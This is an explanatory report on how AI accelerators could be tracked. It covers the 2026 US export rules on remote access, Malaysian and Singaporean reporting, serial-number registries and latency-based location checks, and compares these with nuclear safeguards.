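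An American company can lawfully buy servers from an American supplier without any goods crossing a border at the time of sale. Hao Global, the company in the Houston smuggling case, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that the deal was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. The accelerators or their parts may have entered the United States earlier in a manufacturer's name, among monthly imports of about $20 billion under the server code. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators worth $3.5 billion would be about 1.4 percent of a year's imports at that rate, and its owner might not appear in the import records.

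## Could reporting rules and location checks make accelerators as traceable as nuclear equipment?

Since 19 November 2026, American export rules have covered who uses an accelerator in a foreign data centre as well as who receives it. Data centres and their suppliers must now collect customer information that investigators lacked in the Megaspeed case. But the new monthly reports count accelerators by model and do not list serial numbers, so officials may learn that a company bought 1,000 accelerators but not whether the same 1,000 are in its data centre a year later. A registry of serial numbers and regular location checks could partly fill that gap, although both need the owner's cooperation.

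### What did the US rule of November 2026 change?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments but may still change. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS believes the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. The requirement also covers transfers within each country. A Malaysian distributor that sells H100 servers to another company in Malaysia therefore needs American permission, and its application will record a resale that previously appeared only in private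 invoices.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive accelerators in the five countries without a licence if the seller reports each transaction. According to the National Law Review (2026), the report is due on the first business day of the following month. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the control number, product name, stock code, TPP, quantity and date. An earlier rule, the eCFR's *High performance computers*, similarly requires exporters to report certain computers after shipping them to listed countries.

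The rule also restricts remote access. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its accelerators are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are among the embargoed countries. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the H100's TPP of about 15,800:

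12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 accelerators, or 95 servers with eight each

At the price and power draw used earlier, 95 servers would cost about $27 million and use 1.3 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed's $1.1 billion agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was much larger. It covered 44,820 petaflops, which at 16 bits is about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the limit.

Holland & Knight explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", separate sites that operate as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's accelerators between two connected buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. Chips spread out this way would be better suited to answering users' requests than to training a large model.

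The licence requirement can also arise long after delivery. If a data centre in Johor starts with Malaysian customers and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, the operator must get a licence even though the servers have not moved. Data centres that already provided this much before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, is exempt if the parties file a report.

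### What records will the rule create?

Besides a data centre's name and address, exporters must now obtain information on how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. A supplier that ships without this information takes a serious legal risk, though lawyers describe the rule differently. The National Law Review calls a data centre's refusal to provide it a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping, while Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) write that the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

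| New record | What officials can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application for the five countries | The recipient and stated use of sales that needed no licence before | Sales that the parties hide |
| Monthly report on American-owned buyers | The parties, their parents, the model and the quantity | Serial numbers |
| Records of customer checks | Who rents the computing power, and who owns the customer | Owners whom the customer conceals |
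| Licence application for remote access | Which companies from listed countries receive more than 12 million TPP | Customers below the limit |

The customer records are the largest change, because customs declarations cannot show who logs in to a server. They are also the easiest to falsify. A Chinese company can rent servers through a front company in Singapore, just as Iran's buyers ordered in the name of Sharif University. The rule covers such indirect access, but the data centre has to discover it.

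BIS may also have to defend the remote-access part in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted whether existing law was enough. If a court struck down this part, the five-country licence would probably survive, since it concerns hardware shipments.

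BIS now argues that some remote access has been illegal since 2023. That year's rules required a licence for accelerators "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rules did not expressly mention renting. According to Holland & Knight, BIS reads the phrase to include a Chinese company that paid for the hardware indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If courts accept this reading, the contracts between Speedmatrix and Apex could be evidence of an offence even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

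The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, just below that 50 percent mark. A partner with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition and still provide Chinese customers with 4,900, more than six times the new limit.

### What does Malaysia record?

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. The trade ministry's announcement, *EXPORT, TRANSSHIPMENT AND TRANSIT OF HIGH-PERFORMANCE AI CHIPS OF US ORIGIN* (MITI, 2025), put the requirement into effect the same day. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) attributes a date of July 2026 to the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, but this is almost certainly a mistake for July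 2025.

The permit rests on a catch-all provision in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. The provision requires at least 30 days' notice before someone moves an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be misused. The announcement applies the permit to all exports of these chips, but a trader might argue that the provision covers only suspicious ones. The ministry said it was considering whether to add the chips to its ordinary control list, which would remove that doubt. The ministry did not define "US origin". Nvidia designs its accelerators in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, so a customs form may correctly give another country of origin.

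Imports are less tightly controlled. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and has not required data centres to name their end users. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked Washington for a list of importers so that officials could put them in a registry and watch for re-exports.

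His statement is surprising, because journalists had identified Speedmatrix's imports from Malaysian customs records obtained through commercial services. Customs has the importers' names, but it records the shipments under codes that also cover ordinary servers. An American list would tell officials which names to search for. The new licence applications and monthly reports should contain much of the information for such a list, but American law generally keeps licence files confidential.

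Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose how many accelerators they import and how much electricity they use. A bill on data centres is due in parliament in 2027. Johari has said operators will have to declare only accelerators under American export controls. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that his ministry will tell 117 approved data centre projects about the American requirements once Washington officially communicates them.

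The import count could become the first entry in a registry. Electricity use is a much weaker substitute for that count. Suppose a data centre uses 7,300 megawatt-hours in a month, an average of 10 megawatts, of which cooling takes 2. The table shows what the remaining 8 megawatts could power. The power figures for half-idle servers and for the racks are illustrative.

| Equipment in the data centre | Accelerators |
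|---|---|
| Only eight-accelerator servers, each drawing 14 kilowatts | 4,600 |
| The same servers, half idle and averaging 8 kilowatts | 8,000 |
| Half the power for those busy servers, half for ordinary computers | 2,300 |
| Only racks of 72 newer accelerators, each drawing 140 kilowatts | 4,100, with over twice the computing power of 4,600 H100s |
| Only ordinary computers | 0 |

An electricity meter also cannot detect accelerators in boxes, or show that an operator has sent its Nvidia servers to China and replaced them with Huawei ones. The Huawei accelerators would use electricity without appearing in the declaration.

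Electricity bills can still disprove an operator's claim about its accelerators. An operator that claims to run 20,000 accelerators at full load would need about 35 megawatts before cooling, so a bill for only 10 megawatts would justify a visit. The Keelung order might have failed such a check.

Getting operators to disclose their customers will be harder. When Johari answered questions in November, his ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. According to Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research cited by The Straits Times, confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and landlords who provide only space and power may not know who uses their tenants' machines. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If even a small part of that capacity runs AI servers, many contracts will exceed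 the American limit.

According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore's government tracks how the country's data centres use advanced chips. He also said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but used only 1 percent of the chips. The government's tracking may therefore be accurate but still miss almost all the hardware that Singapore's companies buy.

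### How would a registry of serial numbers work?

Each accelerator already has a serial number, so a registry would mainly have to connect separate companies' records. Nvidia would enter the number at the factory. The server maker would record which server contains the accelerator, and each distributor or buyer would record the next owner and address. The data centre would confirm delivery and report any later sale, move or repair.

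With a registry, officials could trace an accelerator found in the wrong place to its last registered owner. Bloomberg's attempt to trace a rack in Shanghai stopped when Gigabyte declined to name the buyer, a name that investigators would have had from a registry. A registry would also show when one owner had accumulated an unusual number of accelerators through many sellers. The monthly reports proposed by Grunewald and Fist would give officials similar information for sales of more than 100 controlled computers, but reports without serial numbers could not identify the rack.

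A registry entry proves only that someone reported owning an accelerator. The owner could sell it without updating the entry, or list a warehouse as its address. Honest mistakes would also build up as operators replaced broken modules or moved them between servers. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the registry with the hardware, and read serial numbers from running accelerators, since a sticker can be moved to a dummy server.

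Inspectors could detect missing servers without checking every one. Suppose a registry lists 12,500 servers at one site and 95 of them, the equivalent of the new American limit, are missing. Inspectors would need to check about 390 randomly chosen servers, or 3 percent, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The IAEA uses the same kind of sampling to check stocks of nuclear material. The calculation assumes that the operator must produce each chosen server immediately, because with a week's notice the operator could borrow servers from another site.

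The conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set in January 2026 for exports such as the H200 to China already require a laboratory to check every shipment and confirm what the chips can do. The laboratory could record the chips' serial numbers at the same time. Servers going from Taiwan to Malaysia do not pass through such a laboratory.

### What can a location check prove?

An accelerator does not need a satellite receiver to show roughly where it is. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describe a method based on signal delay in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted computer at a known place sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken sets a maximum distance:

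maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to an accelerator and receives the reply 5 milliseconds later, the accelerator is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away and from which a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance would normally be shorter.

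A fast reply proves that the accelerator is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. But busy networks and indirect cable routes can delay a reply, so one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from Shanghai or from a badly connected building in Johor. Using more trusted computers in different cities would narrow the area where the accelerator could be.

Accuracy also matters more in some countries than in others. An error of several hundred kilometres makes little difference when checking whether a server is in Malaysia or China. In northern Vietnam, the same error could place a server in the wrong country, because Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server that replies to Hanoi in 2 milliseconds could be up to 300 kilometres away, a range that includes part of China.

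The method relies on the key staying secret. An owner who extracted it could send the accelerator to Shanghai and have an ordinary computer in Johor sign the replies. Forwarding the messages from Johor to Shanghai would not work, because the extra distance would delay the replies too much. Extracting a key from a modern chip is difficult and may destroy it, but a buyer with thousands of accelerators could risk destroying a few.

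An owner can also avoid the check by disconnecting the accelerator from the internet. Some honest operators do this for security, and a server stored in a warehouse cannot reply either. A missing reply would therefore be a useful warning only if every registered accelerator had to reply regularly and officials investigated those that stopped. Even a perfect location check would not have revealed that Alibaba was using an Nvidia server in Johor from China.

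Nvidia has built software that could help trace accelerators. In December 2025 the company said it was developing a service that lets data centre operators monitor the condition and inventory of their accelerators. Reuters reported that the software could estimate location from communication delays and would be available first for the Blackwell generation. Customers choose whether to install it, so it can help an honest company show where its hardware is but is unlikely to catch a smuggler.

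Legislation could make such checks compulsory. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to report evidence of diversion and to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. In a letter to the Commerce Department that October, Cotton (2025) wrote that Congress was still working on legislation. He proposed testing software checks in Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that had them. He also quoted the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the department to explore location verification. Any version of the bill not enacted by the time the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

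Compulsory checks might also push buyers towards other suppliers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had hidden controls. A check that reports only a signed reply and how long it took to arrive would reveal little about a customer's work, but the customer would have to trust Nvidia's software to do nothing else.

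### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI projects would probably need an international inspection body like the IAEA, and that tracking computing power and energy use could make such a body more practical. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for inspecting AI training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training a large model occupies thousands of specialised chips for a long time, so inspectors could check a sample of them, provided that they also monitored the supply chain for untracked chips.

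Ian Stewart argued against the comparison in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), as did Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the British institute Chatham House in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). One basic difference is that inspectors can weigh uranium, while a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. This is a strong objection to tracking models through hardware, but it does not apply to tracking the accelerators themselves, which nobody can copy like a file and which a developer needs in large numbers to train a new model.

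Accelerators are easier to trace because few companies make them. TSMC produces most of them and Nvidia designs most of those in use, so two companies could start a registry covering much of the world's supply. Controls on pressure transducers had a similar advantage, with fewer than ten suitable makers, but carbon fibre and aluminium came from many more companies. Buyers can still hide who they are, as Huawei allegedly did by buying from TSMC through front companies.

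Iran installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and a large AI cluster may have 100,000 accelerators, so both projects require purchases that are hard to hide if somebody adds them up. But a centrifuge plant cannot run if any essential part is missing. Libya received thousands of components for its main order and could not build a working machine from them because it had no rotors. Accelerators arrive finished, so if customs stops half of a buyer's servers, the other half still work, and the buyer can train a smaller model or wait longer for the same one.

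Civilian demand makes illicit shipments of accelerators harder to spot than those of nuclear equipment. Centrifuge rotors have almost no ordinary customers, so a single undeclared shipment is suspicious. The American limit of about 760 H100s is 0.003 percent of the world's estimated stock, most of which companies use for lawful business. Even an accelerator in China may be legal. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that American officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though companies may not have delivered them all. A registry would need to include licences as well as locations, or inspectors would confuse permitted chips with diverted ones.

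Under the Additional Protocol, governments also report exports of specially designed nuclear equipment to the IAEA, and Iran's former Procurement Channel required approval for listed goods. No international body collects reports on accelerators. The United States will hold most of the new records. Malaysia is asking for importers' names, and Singapore has complained that it received "limited information or assistance" from American officials during its 2025 investigation. If those three governments agreed to share serial numbers, they would cover some of the main smuggling routes without a new agency, but China would not have to report what arrived.

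Substitutes limit how well both nuclear equipment and accelerators can be traced. Iraq turned to electromagnetic separation, which needed less foreign equipment than centrifuges, but it still had to produce enriched uranium, which inspectors can measure. There is no equivalent material that all AI developers must use. They can buy Huawei accelerators, keep older Nvidia models running or find ways to train a model with less computing power. Malaysia's disclosure rules will leave out Chinese-made accelerators, so a data centre that replaced all its Nvidia hardware with Huawei's could report zero accelerators while using as much electricity as before.
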